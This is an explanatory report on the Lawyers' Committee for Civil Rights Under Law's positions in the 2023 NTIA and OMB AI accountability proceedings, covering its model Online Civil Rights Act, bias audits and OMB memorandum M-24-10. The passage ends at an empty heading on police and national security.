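# The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's comments to NTIA and OMB on AI accountability

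## What did the Lawyers' Committee file in 2023, and why?

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is a nonpartisan, nonprofit legal organization in Washington that works against racial discrimination. President John F. Kennedy asked for its creation in 1963 to bring lawyers in private practice into that work. Its Digital Justice Initiative, which deals with technology, brings lawsuits and presses for laws and regulations on discriminatory algorithms, surveillance, online hate and voter suppression.

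In 2023 two federal bodies asked the public how to hold artificial intelligence (AI) to account. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked about AI systems in general. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda direct federal agencies, asked about those agencies' own use of AI. No text of a comment from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has turned up in either proceeding. The group's *Executive Branch Advocacy* page doesn't list one, but the page's newest item dates from August 2021, so the group may still have filed one. Other documents show the group's position: a letter to OMB's director that it signed in June 2023, its earlier comments to other agencies, and the model Online Civil Rights Act that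 it published in December 2023.

### Two requests for comment

A request for comment is a published notice inviting anyone to send views to an agency before it acts or issues a report. The agency collects the replies in a public file called a docket. Commenters can offer evidence, arguments and proposed wording to the officials doing the drafting, but the agency is free to reject what they send.

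When an agency makes a regulation, it has to answer significant objections raised in comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. The Lawyers' Committee filed comments of this kind with the Federal Communications Commission on February 21, 2023. *Comments in Response to the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Brody and Ansari, 2023) addressed the commission's planned rules against digital discrimination, meaning unequal access to broadband. Neither NTIA nor OMB was making a regulation of that kind, so the law gave comments to them less weight.

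NTIA opened docket NTIA-2023-0005 on April 13, 2023, with 34 questions about audits, assessments, certifications and other ways of giving outsiders reason to trust an AI system. Comments were due on June 12. NTIA (2023) told commenters that it would use their answers to write a report, which it issued in March 2024. Such a report can recommend that other agencies or Congress act, but it isn't binding. Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, reported that about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations. About 37% of the organizations (roughly 65) were nonprofit advocacy groups, and 48% (roughly 84) were companies and trade associations. An NTIA employee read every comment.

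OMB's proceeding, docket OMB-2023-0020, followed President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. The comment from EPIC, a privacy organization in Washington, cites the request as published on November 3, and comments were due on December 5, so the public had 32 days to respond, compared with the 60 NTIA had allowed. OMB asked for views on a draft memorandum, and the final version, M-24-10, came out in March 2024. The proceeding carried more force than NTIA's because agencies must follow OMB memoranda, but its reach was narrower because a memorandum affects private companies only where they do business with the government. Since OMB had supplied a draft, commenters could ask for changes to specific phrases. For example, the draft required agencies to consult the public "to the extent practicable", and the research institute Data & Society wanted those words removed, according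 to Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024), a summary of nine groups' requests.

### How past discrimination gets into a system

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law bases its requests in all of these forums on the claim that AI models can repeat past discrimination. If a model is trained on records in which employers, lenders or police treated Black people worse, it can learn that pattern, and whoever buys the model then applies it to every person they screen. The group warns on the Initiative's current page that such systems can "automate bias at scale".

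In a May 2024 comment to the Justice Department, the Center for American Progress (CAP), a think tank, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2024) pointed to software that predicts crime rates, whose training data contain many inaccuracies and reflect the inequities of the criminal justice system. If a police department has patrolled Black neighborhoods more heavily for years, it will have recorded more offenses there, partly because more officers were there to record them. Software that learns from those records will recommend more patrols on the same streets, and the resulting arrests will go into the next round of training data. Removing race from the data does not reliably help, because a home address can stand in for it.

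The group limits this claim to systems that developers have not "carefully designed and tested", which is much of the reason its proposals rely so heavily on testing. But it also argues that a facial recognition tool with no bias of its own can still do harm, because police can use it to make a discriminatory practice more efficient. Testing for accuracy would miss this harm, since an auditor who compared error rates by race would pass the tool.

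The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has also broadened its concerns about algorithms. An earlier version of its *Digital Justice Initiative* page covered companies that use algorithms to make decisions about economic opportunities such as jobs and housing. The current version adds policing, voting, and access to public services and benefits. NTIA's questions fit the earlier concern, and OMB's draft the newer ones.

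### Disparate impact, audits and impact assessments

Disparate impact is a practice's unequal effect on a protected group. If the effect is not justified, it can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. For example, software that screens job applicants might pass 50 of every 100 white applicants but only 25 of every 100 Black applicants. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, a rejected applicant does not have to prove that anyone intended this, and the gap itself can make the initial case. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the best-performing group's as evidence of a problem, and here the ratio is one half. The employer must then show that the screen relates to the job and that the business needs it. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying another screen that would serve the employer as well with a smaller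 gap, if the employer refuses to adopt it. The doctrine is important for AI because a statistical model has no motive for a plaintiff to uncover.

An audit examines an AI system against stated criteria. It counts as independent when someone other than the system's developer or user does it. For the hiring software, an auditor might run a few thousand past applications through it and compare the pass rates by race. An impact assessment is a written account of a system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and affected groups. The responsible organization writes it before using the system and updates it afterwards. In its assessment, the employer would have to state what the software is for and which applicants it might wrongly reject, which would leave a record of what the employer knew and why it went ahead.

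Certification is a further step, which Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) defines as a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria set in advance. Commenters did not necessarily want NTIA to choose among these tools. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023), for example, urged it to plan for several overlapping mechanisms.

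The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had already taken a position on algorithmic impact assessments. Its *Privacy Legislation and Regulation* page includes them in what a federal privacy law should contain, along with protections against discrimination and strong enforcement. In July 2022 the group endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would have prohibited discriminatory uses of data.

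### The group's AI advocacy before June 2023

The group had sought a civil rights law for the internet since at least August 2018, when Kristen Clarke, then its president, and David Brody argued for one in the newspaper *The Hill*. In 2019 it worked with Free press, a media advocacy group, to write a model privacy bill with sections on discrimination and equal opportunity. It then turned increasingly to regulators. On July 1, 2021, it joined other groups in telling federal financial regulators that lenders must design, test and monitor their AI models carefully, or risk repeating the redlining that shut Black neighborhoods out of credit. In November 2021, it asked California's new privacy agency to prohibit discriminatory uses of consumer data.

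The Lawyers' Committee's broadest statement from this period was a July 13, 2021 letter to the White House, ACLU's *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021). Twenty-seven organizations signed it, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listed first. They complained that OMB's existing AI guidance, from November 2020, put innovation and growth ahead of guardrails against bias. They also faulted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, for not making civil rights safeguards "a threshold condition" for the government's own use of AI. Two years before OMB published its draft, the Lawyers' Committee had therefore endorsed the idea that an agency should meet certain conditions before using AI.

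The letter included three memos, on hiring, housing and financial services. Not every signatory of the letter endorsed every recommendation in the memos, but the Lawyers' Committee was one of eight organizations behind the hiring memo. Clarke, by then head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, was among the officials who received the letter.

That memo discusses government audits, and it covers audits in more detail than the other early documents. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the Labor Department office that polices federal contractors, selected several thousand employers a year for a routine audit but did not ask them what technology they used to choose among applicants. The memo proposed that each employer hand over its selection procedures for every job, its methods for checking those procedures for unequal effects, and any alternatives it offered to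 applicants with disabilities. The eight groups also wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, to open investigations on its own initiative, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them and, as of January 2021, the commission had not acted on any complaint about the new hiring technologies.

The Lawyers' Committee also sought action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC's authority covers most of the economy, whereas civil rights statutes cover particular areas such as jobs, housing and credit. The Lawyers' Committee argued that using personal data to discriminate, on purpose or through disparate impact, is itself an unfair trade practice. In August 2021 the Digital Justice Initiative led 25 organizations in asking the FTC to write rules on commercial data practices and to set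 up an office of civil rights. A year later the FTC invited comments on possible rules. The Lawyers' Committee filed its comments on November 21, 2022, according to a footnote in a later filing by Upturn (2023), a technology and justice nonprofit. It also signed a joint letter in the same proceeding, Upturn's *Letter to the FTC on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking*.

### Who signed what in 2023

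The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition with more than 230 member organizations, also filed comments with both NTIA and OMB. These are separate from the Lawyers' Committee's comments, though a reader could easily confuse them. The letterhead of the NTIA comment from The Leadership Conference (2023) lists Damon Hewitt, the Lawyers' Committee's president, on the coalition's board of directors, but the Lawyers' Committee is not among the organizations named as joining the comment. It is also missing from The Leadership Conference's *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023) and from a second joint comment to OMB, led by CAP, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge (2023). It did sign the June letter to OMB's director, The Leadership Conference's *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights*.

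| Date in 2023 | Document | Sent to | Organizations signing | Lawyers' Committee among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 21 | Comment by Brody and Ansari | Federal Communications Commission | 1 | Yes |
| June 12 | Comment by The Leadership Conference | NTIA | 8 | No |
| June 13 | Letter published by The Leadership Conference | OMB and two other White House offices | 63 | Yes |
| December 5 | Comment by The Leadership Conference | OMB | 39 | No |
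| December 5 | Comment by CAP, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge | OMB | 21 | No |

Allied groups in this field agree on a great deal, but one group's filing doesn't reliably show another's position. In the two comments of December 5, for example, the Leadership Conference counted explainability and transparency among the sound requirements already in OMB's draft, while CAP, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge thought the draft lacked a requirement of notice and explanation and asked OMB to add one.

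The June letter is the closest thing to a Lawyers' Committee position on OMB's memorandum. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights* (2023), another signatory's copy, dates it June 13, the day after NTIA's deadline. Its first request concerned the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document of October 2022 that set out five principles:

- safe and effective systems
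- protection against algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice and explanation
- a human alternative to the automated system

The signatories asked OMB to turn the nonbinding Blueprint into binding policy for every automated system that the government "develops, deploys, uses, acquires, or otherwise funds", and to take public input while doing so. Including systems that the government "funds" would have extended the rules to the states, cities and police departments that buy software with federal grants.

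In the same letter, the 63 organizations asked for further guidance from the agencies that enforce employment and labor law, and for care in how the Justice Department funds and uses police technology. They all had to agree on the text, so it reflects their shared positions. They also wrote it almost five months before OMB released its draft, so it doesn't show what the Lawyers' Committee thought of the draft's particular clauses. In March 2024, Hewitt called the finished memorandum "a significant step" toward meaningful safeguards on the government's use of AI, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

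## How should AI systems be tested for discrimination, and by whom?

The Lawyers' Committee gave its most detailed answer to this question in the Online Civil Rights Act, a model bill it drafted in the hope that a legislator would introduce it. The group published the bill in December 2023, six months after NTIA's deadline for comments, so it is evidence of the group's position then, not of what it told NTIA in June. The best source for the civil rights arguments that did reach NTIA is the Leadership Conference's comment, which the Lawyers' Committee did not sign. Both documents call for companies to be required to test an AI system for discrimination before using it on people, and for someone outside the company to check.

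### The Online Civil Rights Act

On the web page for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act*, David Brody, managing attorney of the group's Digital Justice Initiative, calls the bill a roadmap for Congress. The bill draws on several existing proposals, including California's Assembly Bill 331 and the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act. It also adapts the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which the group endorsed in 2022.

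The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* would put duties on developers, who make an algorithmic system, and on deployers, who use it on people. With hiring software, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. According to the bill's summary, section 101 would prohibit both from offering, licensing or using an algorithm that discriminates by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The ban includes disparate impact, so a company could not defend itself just by showing that it did not intend to discriminate. Companies could still use algorithms to check for discrimination or to diversify their pools of applicants and customers. Without that exception, a company might worry that sorting people by race for a test was unlawful.

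Section 102 sets out the testing:

1. Before release, developers and deployers carry out a short evaluation of whether the algorithm could plausibly cause a harm that the bill covers.
2. If harm is plausible, they must hire an independent auditor. The auditor examines the algorithm's design, how it works, how it might discriminate and how to reduce the harm. The evaluation has to describe the algorithm in enough detail for outside researchers to assess its risks and limitations.
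3. Once the algorithm is in use, the deployer assesses it every year, recording any harm and any change in how it uses the algorithm.
4. The developer reviews the deployer's assessments.
5. The evaluations and assessments go to the FTC, and the companies post summaries on their own websites.

The independent auditor is involved only at step 2. The companies decide for themselves whether harm is plausible, and the deployer does its own annual assessment. A vendor that wanted to avoid an audit could conclude that its software posed no plausible risk. But it would have to put that conclusion in writing, and a regulator or plaintiff could use the document against it if the software later turned out to discriminate. The Lawyers' Committee gives this "paper trail for enforcement" as one of the section's purposes.

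Other parts of the bill make skipping the test riskier. Sections 201 to 204 require algorithms to be safe and effective. An algorithm counts as safe only if it has had its evaluation and assessments and the company has taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. An untested algorithm would therefore be illegal even if nobody could show that it had hurt anyone. Sections 401 to 404 require a short, readable notice telling people that a company is using an algorithm and why, so a rejected job applicant would know that software was involved.

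The FTC could enforce the law and write regulations under it, and state officials and individuals could sue. Individuals' right to sue, called a private right of action, is probably the most important of these powers for the testing scheme, because the FTC would struggle to check every company's claim that harm was implausible.

### What an audit would find

In a hypothetical example, an auditor runs 1,000 past job applications from white applicants and 1,000 from Black applicants through a vendor's screening software. The auditor then runs the same applications through an alternative version that predicts job performance equally well.

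| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Gap | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current software | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20 points | 0.60 |
| Alternative version | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 7 points | 0.86 |

The ratio is the Black pass rate divided by the white pass rate. The current software's ratio is well below the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.80, while the alternative's ratio meets it.

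The guideline is a rule of thumb, though, and does not determine whether either version is legal. The ratio means little when there are very few applicants. If the software had passed 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would also be 0.60, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. A ratio above 0.80 can still indicate a real disparity when there are many applicants. If race made no difference to an applicant's chance of passing, a gap as large as the alternative's 7 points would occur in fewer than 1 in 500 such tests. The 1978 federal guidelines allow for both situations. The four-fifths figure comes from employment law, so a landlord or a lender can't assume that it applies to them.

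An employer who could justify the current software might still lose in court for refusing to adopt the other version, which lawyers would call a less discriminatory alternative. That version would pass 120 more Black applicants and 10 fewer white ones, with no loss of accuracy. The employer might reply that it would have to interview more people, since the alternative passes 910 applicants instead of 800, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give that extra cost.

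A rejected applicant has almost no way of finding such an alternative, because only the developer can retrain or adjust the model. In NTIA's report, Goodman noted that a researcher who wants to know whether a system has discriminated may need only its inputs and outputs. Those are enough to calculate the 0.60, but the auditor would usually need access to the model or its training data to look for a better version. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's race, or be able to estimate it well, and Goodman pointed out that many organizations lack the data for such tests. The Lawyers' Committee's summary calls for the auditor to evaluate how to mitigate harm. It doesn't mention searching for alternative models, though a good auditor would probably have to do so.

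### The case for making tests compulsory

In June 2023, the Leadership Conference told NTIA that no law required companies to test or audit an AI system, so nothing would stop a harmful one until it had hurt people. The coalition wanted companies to demonstrate that a system was safe and fair before using it for anything with serious consequences. It also asked for testing both before release and in the field, consultation with the communities affected, and an independent evaluation to confirm the company's results. It said companies should not use a system if they could not explain how it reached or informed a decision.

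The coalition also recommended civil rights audits, which look at how well a whole company handles civil rights. Such an audit might examine who can stop a product launch, which a test of the software alone would not reveal. OpenAI and Microsoft had recently proposed licensing AI and creating a new federal agency to oversee it. The coalition thought these ideas might have merit but would take time, and it wanted existing agencies to have the money and authority to act in the meantime.

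The engineering association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is a clear conflict of interest, according to Goodman. But outside auditors can have conflicts too. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that companies may avoid rigorous auditors and hire superficial ones. Data & Society suggested finding other ways to fund audits. The Online Civil Rights Act leaves this problem largely unsolved, since the developer and deployer choose the auditor. Still, an auditor who knows that the FTC will receive the evaluation has some reason to be careful.

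### The case against

Many businesses accepted that companies should assess their AI systems but did not want the law to require independent audits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the largest business lobby in the country, asked NTIA for a flexible, voluntary, risk-based framework in which government would work with companies, academics and civil society. It pointed to partnerships that were already addressing harmful bias. On this view, companies would find and fix problems sooner if they could adapt their methods to each product.

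Civil rights groups replied that companies had been given the chance to regulate themselves. The Leadership Conference thought civil rights too important to leave to industry, and it doubted that companies calling for regulation would support rules with any force. It cited California's Assembly Bill 331, which would have required risk assessments before some uses of AI. The coalition considered the bill limited and hard to enforce, but industry still opposed it. This is reasonable evidence that part of the industry objected to having legal duties at all, though a company could also have opposed the bill over its details.

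The software industry association SIIA (2023) cited principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The principles say companies might conduct or allow audits "where justified", with responsibilities that depend on their role, the context and their ability to act. A vendor that sells a general tool, for example, may not know that a customer is using it to reject tenants. The Leadership Conference agreed that different uses may need different tests but wanted the ban on discrimination to apply to all uses. The Online Civil Rights Act partly addresses the vendor's limited knowledge by having the deployer assess the system in use and the developer review the results.

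BSA, another software trade group, took a position between the two sides. Goodman reported that it supported legally requiring both developers and deployers to conduct impact assessments, but opposed requiring companies to publish them. BSA argued that companies would look less hard for problems if they expected to publish their assessments. This is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on candid self-criticism. The Lawyers' Committee's bill only partly addresses it, since the public would see summaries while the FTC would receive the evaluations and assessments themselves.

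Cost was another objection. The Chamber's technology center estimated that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a large vendor could absorb more easily than a start-up. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, replied that audits cost little compared with developing the system. The Leadership Conference compared the dispute to the one over seatbelts and airbags, which carmakers first resisted and now compete on. The bill's short first evaluation would also spare companies with low-risk products the cost of an auditor. A small company with a high-risk product would still have to pay for one, and the comparison with cars does little to answer that objection.

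The hardest objection to answer was about what counts as an audit. According to Goodman, the accounting firm PwC told NTIA that the word "audit" is little guide to how much checking was done, or how far to trust the findings, unless it refers to generally accepted standards. Accountants already have established standards for checking a company's books in a financial audit. The HR Policy Association, which represents human resources executives at large employers, argued on similar grounds against compulsory outside audits of hiring software, saying there were no mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias.

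In the invented example, one auditor could approve the alternative version because its ratio is above 0.80, while another could report a disparity too large to be due to chance, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. The Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much difference between groups is acceptable. Setting that limit is a policy decision, and engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to make it.

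Civil rights and research groups gave more specific answers. Data & Society began its comment by distinguishing certifications, audits and assessments. The Leadership Conference pointed to the National Fair Housing Alliance's February 2022 framework for auditing housing and lending algorithms. That framework covers a model from before its development through monitoring in use. The Online Civil Rights Act lists what the auditor must examine. None of these gives a number for an acceptable disparity. But courts have decided disparate impact cases for decades without a uniform threshold, and companies have little reason to pay for better standards while audits remain optional.

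### What NTIA recommended in March 2024

NTIA's position was closer to that of the civil rights groups than to the Chamber's. The sixth of the eight recommendations in its report was that federal agencies should use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems "as needed". Goodman wrote that evaluation of some systems should begin before release and continue afterwards. The report acknowledged the objections about cost and the lack of standards, and argued that shared standards and companies' own internal assessments could keep costs down. It also recommended that agencies help write guidelines for audits and auditors, and that the government support datasets for testing systems for equity.

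NTIA did not define "high-risk" for the whole economy. Its administrator, Alan Davidson, told reporters that the meaning would differ by sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). NTIA's report described the lists of rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses in OMB's draft memorandum as a promising approach.

| | Online Civil Rights Act | NTIA's report |
|---|---|---|
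| New ban on algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| When an independent evaluation is compulsory | Whenever harm is plausible | When an agency decides that a high-risk system needs one |
| Testing after release | Every year, by the deployer | Ongoing for some systems |
| Who sees the results | The FTC, with summaries for the public | Possibly a government registry of audits |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes | No recommendation |

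The two therefore agree that some companies should have to let outsiders test their systems, and that testing should continue after release. They differ most on who decides when testing is required. The bill would require any vendor whose software could plausibly discriminate to hire an auditor, regardless of what any agency thought. NTIA's recommendation would take effect only when an agency with the right powers chose to act, and NTIA accepted that some agencies might need new authority.

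NTIA also left the consequences of a bad audit mostly to others. It treated liability for harm from AI as largely outside the report's scope and recommended that agencies work on it. Goodman did recognize the problem the private right of action is meant to address, which is that people an AI system discriminates against often can't prove it or don't know a system was involved. Better disclosure and evaluation would help them bring claims under existing law. The report's list of what an audit should cover includes data quality and whether the company consulted affected communities, but it sets no threshold for disparities between groups.

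Other commenters, including the union federation AFL-CIO, also asked for mandatory audits, so the overlap is not evidence that the Lawyers' Committee persuaded NTIA. In the chapters on evaluation and liability, Goodman cites the Leadership Conference on the need for people from outside the industry to help write standards, but does not cite the Lawyers' Committee.

NTIA's last recommendation was that the government require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt "sound AI governance and assurance practices" for AI used in their federally funded work. This was close to what the joint letter that the Lawyers' Committee signed in June 2023 had requested, which was federal rules covering AI that the government funds. The requirement could cover a police department that buys software with a federal grant, although the department might satisfy it without hiring an independent auditor.

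## What should a federal agency have to do before it uses AI on people?

NTIA's recommendations dealt mainly with private companies, while OMB's memorandum covered federal agencies. The memorandum required agencies to assess an AI system in writing, test it in realistic conditions, check it for discrimination, and stop using it if they could not control the risks. The Lawyers' Committee commented on the final version in a March 2024 press statement. In May it joined 15 other groups in a comment on police use of AI. The arguments over particular clauses of the draft come from other groups' comments and OMB's reply.

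OMB's director, Shalanda Young, released the draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2023 (Young, 2023). She issued the final version, M-24-10, under the same title on March 28, 2024 (Young, 2024), and it applied until OMB replaced it in April 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), published the same day as M-24-10, describes what OMB did with the 208 comments it received but does not name the commenters.

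### Which uses counted as rights-impacting

The main safeguards applied only to safety-impacting AI, such as software that controls a dam, and rights-impacting AI. In the draft, AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on an individual's or community's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. In M-24-10, Young narrowed the definition to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision about "a specific individual or entity".

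Both changes could narrow the definition. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for possible fraud, and a caseworker then decides whether to stop payment. The model's score is a basis for that decision, but the agency could argue that the principal basis is the caseworker's own reading of the file, even if caseworkers with hundreds of flags to review usually follow the score. Removing "community" makes it easier to argue that software forecasting crime by neighborhood falls outside the definition, because its output isn't about any particular person.

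OMB's draft also listed 11 groups of uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting, so that agencies would not have to start from the definition every time. The groups included law enforcement, immigration, housing, employment, health care, credit and child welfare. Fraud detection was in the group on government benefits. A use could be covered without being on the list.

An agency's chief AI officer, a post every agency had to fill, could rebut the presumption for a particular system after assessing its risks in the setting where the agency would use it. If the officer concluded that the system did not meet the definition, the minimum practices did not apply, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. CAP, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge wanted agencies to publish these decisions, and M-24-10 required a public summary of each one, with its justification, as far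 as the law allowed. But the narrower definition made the presumption easier to rebut.

Commenters disagreed about how broad the list should be. Some thought the definitions would cover harmless uses. Four of the nine groups in the Center for Democracy & Technology's joint summary wanted OMB to keep every item. Commenters also asked OMB to add AI used by public housing authorities and AI that interferes with union organizing. OMB added some uses and removed others. It refused to adopt a closed list because it could not foresee every use across the government. It also refused to copy the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act.

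The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023) proposed letting the public ask OMB or an agency to treat a use of AI as rights-impacting. It argued that the people subject to a technology are often best placed to identify its harms. M-24-10 left that decision with agency officials.

### A fraud model, step by step

If the agency wants to buy its fraud model from a contractor, M-24-10 would require it to complete several steps before using the model on real claims. The figures here are invented to illustrate those steps.

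The agency would begin with an impact assessment. It would state what the model is for and what benefit it expects, preferably as a number, such as the dollars of improper payments stopped. It would identify the people most affected and the ways the model could fail. It would also describe where the data came from and how representative they were, which would matter if, for example, investigators had mostly looked into claims from certain neighborhoods. The agency was not supposed to use AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks.

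The agency would then have to test the model in conditions as close as possible to real use. Even if a contractor refused to hand over the model's code, the agency could run old claims through the model and compare its flags with what investigators found. For example, it might test 10,000 claims from Black claimants and 10,000 from white claimants, with 200 fraudulent claims in each group.

| | Black claimants | White claimants |
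|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 980 of 9,800 (10%) | 392 of 9,800 (4%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 14% | 29% |

The agency then needs an independent evaluation of the impact assessment and the test results. The independence requirement was weak, since the reviewer could be the chief AI officer or another office in the same agency, so long as they had not been directly involved in developing the system. The Online Civil Rights Act would have required an outside auditor wherever harm was plausible. An internal reviewer would see that the model caught 320 frauds and wrongly flagged 1,372 honest people. Whether that is acceptable depends a great deal on what happens to the people flagged, because a phone call to check a document does much less harm than a month without benefits.

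Once the model is in use, the agency has to monitor it. People must review its risks at least once a year and repeat the real-world test, because fraud changes and agencies find new uses for software they already own. The agency also has to train caseworkers to interpret the scores, and it must decide which actions the model may not take without additional human oversight.

Because the model is rights-impacting, the agency must also look for discrimination before using it. It must check whether the model uses race or another protected characteristic, whether another variable could stand in for one, and whether performance differs significantly between groups. In the example, an honest Black claimant is two and a half times as likely to be flagged as an honest white claimant. An agency that measured only the detection rate would miss this, because the model catches fraud equally well in both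 groups. The agency would have to reduce disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, perhaps by removing a variable or flagging only higher scores.

Under the final version, an agency that could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the model for decisions. The draft covered any significant disparity, but it said only that agencies "should not" use a tool if they could not adequately mitigate the disparity. Neither version defined how large a disparity had to be to count as significant. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had asked for guidance on acceptable tests and tolerances, since staff would otherwise have to decide for themselves what was "fair".

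The test also requires data on race, which a benefits agency may not have. Some commenters wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make such data easier to collect, while others feared that agencies would use the data for other purposes. OMB settled on steps agencies could take with readily available data. This avoids creating new records of people's race, but it could leave an agency unable to find a gap like the one in the table.

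Upturn (2023) thought the draft's testing rules would begin "a landmark effort" to evaluate algorithms in civil rights areas. Upturn and other groups also wanted OMB to consider requiring agencies to search for less discriminatory algorithms. M-24-10 required agencies to mitigate disparities but did not specifically require that search. An agency could therefore adjust the contractor's model without checking whether another model would catch as much fraud with fewer false flags.

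The agency must also consult the affected communities. It might consult a legal aid group that represents claimants, but it need not warn the people it is investigating. When the model contributes to a denial, the agency must tell the claimant, provide a way to get in touch and explain any right to appeal. The claimant can then ask for a person to reconsider the denial, where practicable, and the agency can use its existing appeals process for this.

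The last safeguard is the right to opt out and have a person do the work instead. M-24-10 did not require this for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. Claimants therefore could not stop the model from screening their claims, though they could challenge a decision after it had flagged them.

### What changed after the comments

The table compares the two versions on the points that most affect someone in the claimant's position.

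| | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for agencies | August 1, 2024 | December 1, 2024 |
| Consultation | "To the extent practicable" | Mandatory, with room to consult representatives in fraud and police cases |
| Notice to the individual | Where practicable, if AI meaningfully influenced a decision | If AI led to an adverse decision |
| Reconsideration by a person | Mandatory | Where practicable |
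| Opt-out | Where practicable | Where practicable, with exceptions for fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations |

The comments therefore pushed OMB in different directions. Data & Society got OMB to remove "to the extent practicable" from the consultation rule, but OMB added similar words to the rule on reconsideration. Several groups also wanted agencies to be required to explain their AI-driven decisions. M-24-10 required agencies to meet any duties to explain that they already had, so it added little for a claimant whose benefits program had no such duty.

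The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights raised a more serious objection, that the draft's notice and remedy rules fell short of the constitutional minimum for due process when the government takes benefits away. OMB answered that its practices added to existing law and did not replace it. That is legally correct, but an agency that treated the memorandum as a complete checklist could still give claimants too little notice.

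Other commenters told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that the August deadline was too early and that vendors could not document every source in a huge training dataset without revealing trade secrets. OMB moved the deadline to December. It said agencies could rely on "sufficient descriptive information" from a vendor when they could not get the data, but it kept some data requirements because flawed training data affects how a system performs. One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal authority to make agencies stop using AI. OMB cited two recent statutes and its older power over government information policy.

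Some commenters who were concerned about burden still supported safeguards. Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group, said the draft generally struck a thoughtful balance between the benefits of AI and "responsible safeguards". The Legal Defense Fund (2023), a civil rights law organization, thought the minimum practices were promising, including for law enforcement technologies.

### Waivers and civil rights officials

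The chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices even when AI was plainly rights-impacting. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would reduce the overall protection of people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The benefits agency might say that immediately notifying flagged claimants would help organized fraudsters learn how the model works.

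Under the draft, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, unless circumstances changed significantly or the officer revoked it. Groups in the Center for Democracy & Technology's summary wanted time limits, a strong presumption against waivers and some practices that no one could waive. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted people to be able to appeal a waiver to another senior official. In M-24-10, OMB required officers to certify each year that their waivers were still valid and to publish a summary of each one. OMB did not add an automatic end date or an appeal.

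Publishing the reasons for a waiver lets journalists and advocates challenge it, but only after the chief AI officer has granted it. The officer also had to promote AI within the agency and remove barriers to its use, which is probably the bigger weakness. An official with that job may be too ready to decide that a safeguard impedes operations.

One way to counter this was civil rights review, in which an agency examines its use of AI for discrimination with help from civil rights officials. Both the draft and the final memo, M-24-10, required large agencies to include these officials on their AI governance boards. M-24-10 also required chief AI officers to work with them to identify rights-impacting AI, which the draft had not spelled out. But it required the boards to meet only twice a year, instead of quarterly as in the draft.

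The Legal Defense Fund and Upturn wanted civil rights offices to take part in waiver decisions and chief AI officers to have civil rights expertise. The Leadership Conference wanted agencies to establish and fund civil rights offices for this work. M-24-10 required the officer to coordinate with "other relevant officials" on a waiver, without requiring that these include civil rights staff. OMB also declined to set special qualifications for officers at law enforcement agencies, because it wanted rules to suit every kind of agency. A civil rights official at the benefits agency could object to the fraud model, but the memorandum gave them no power to block it.

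### Police and national security

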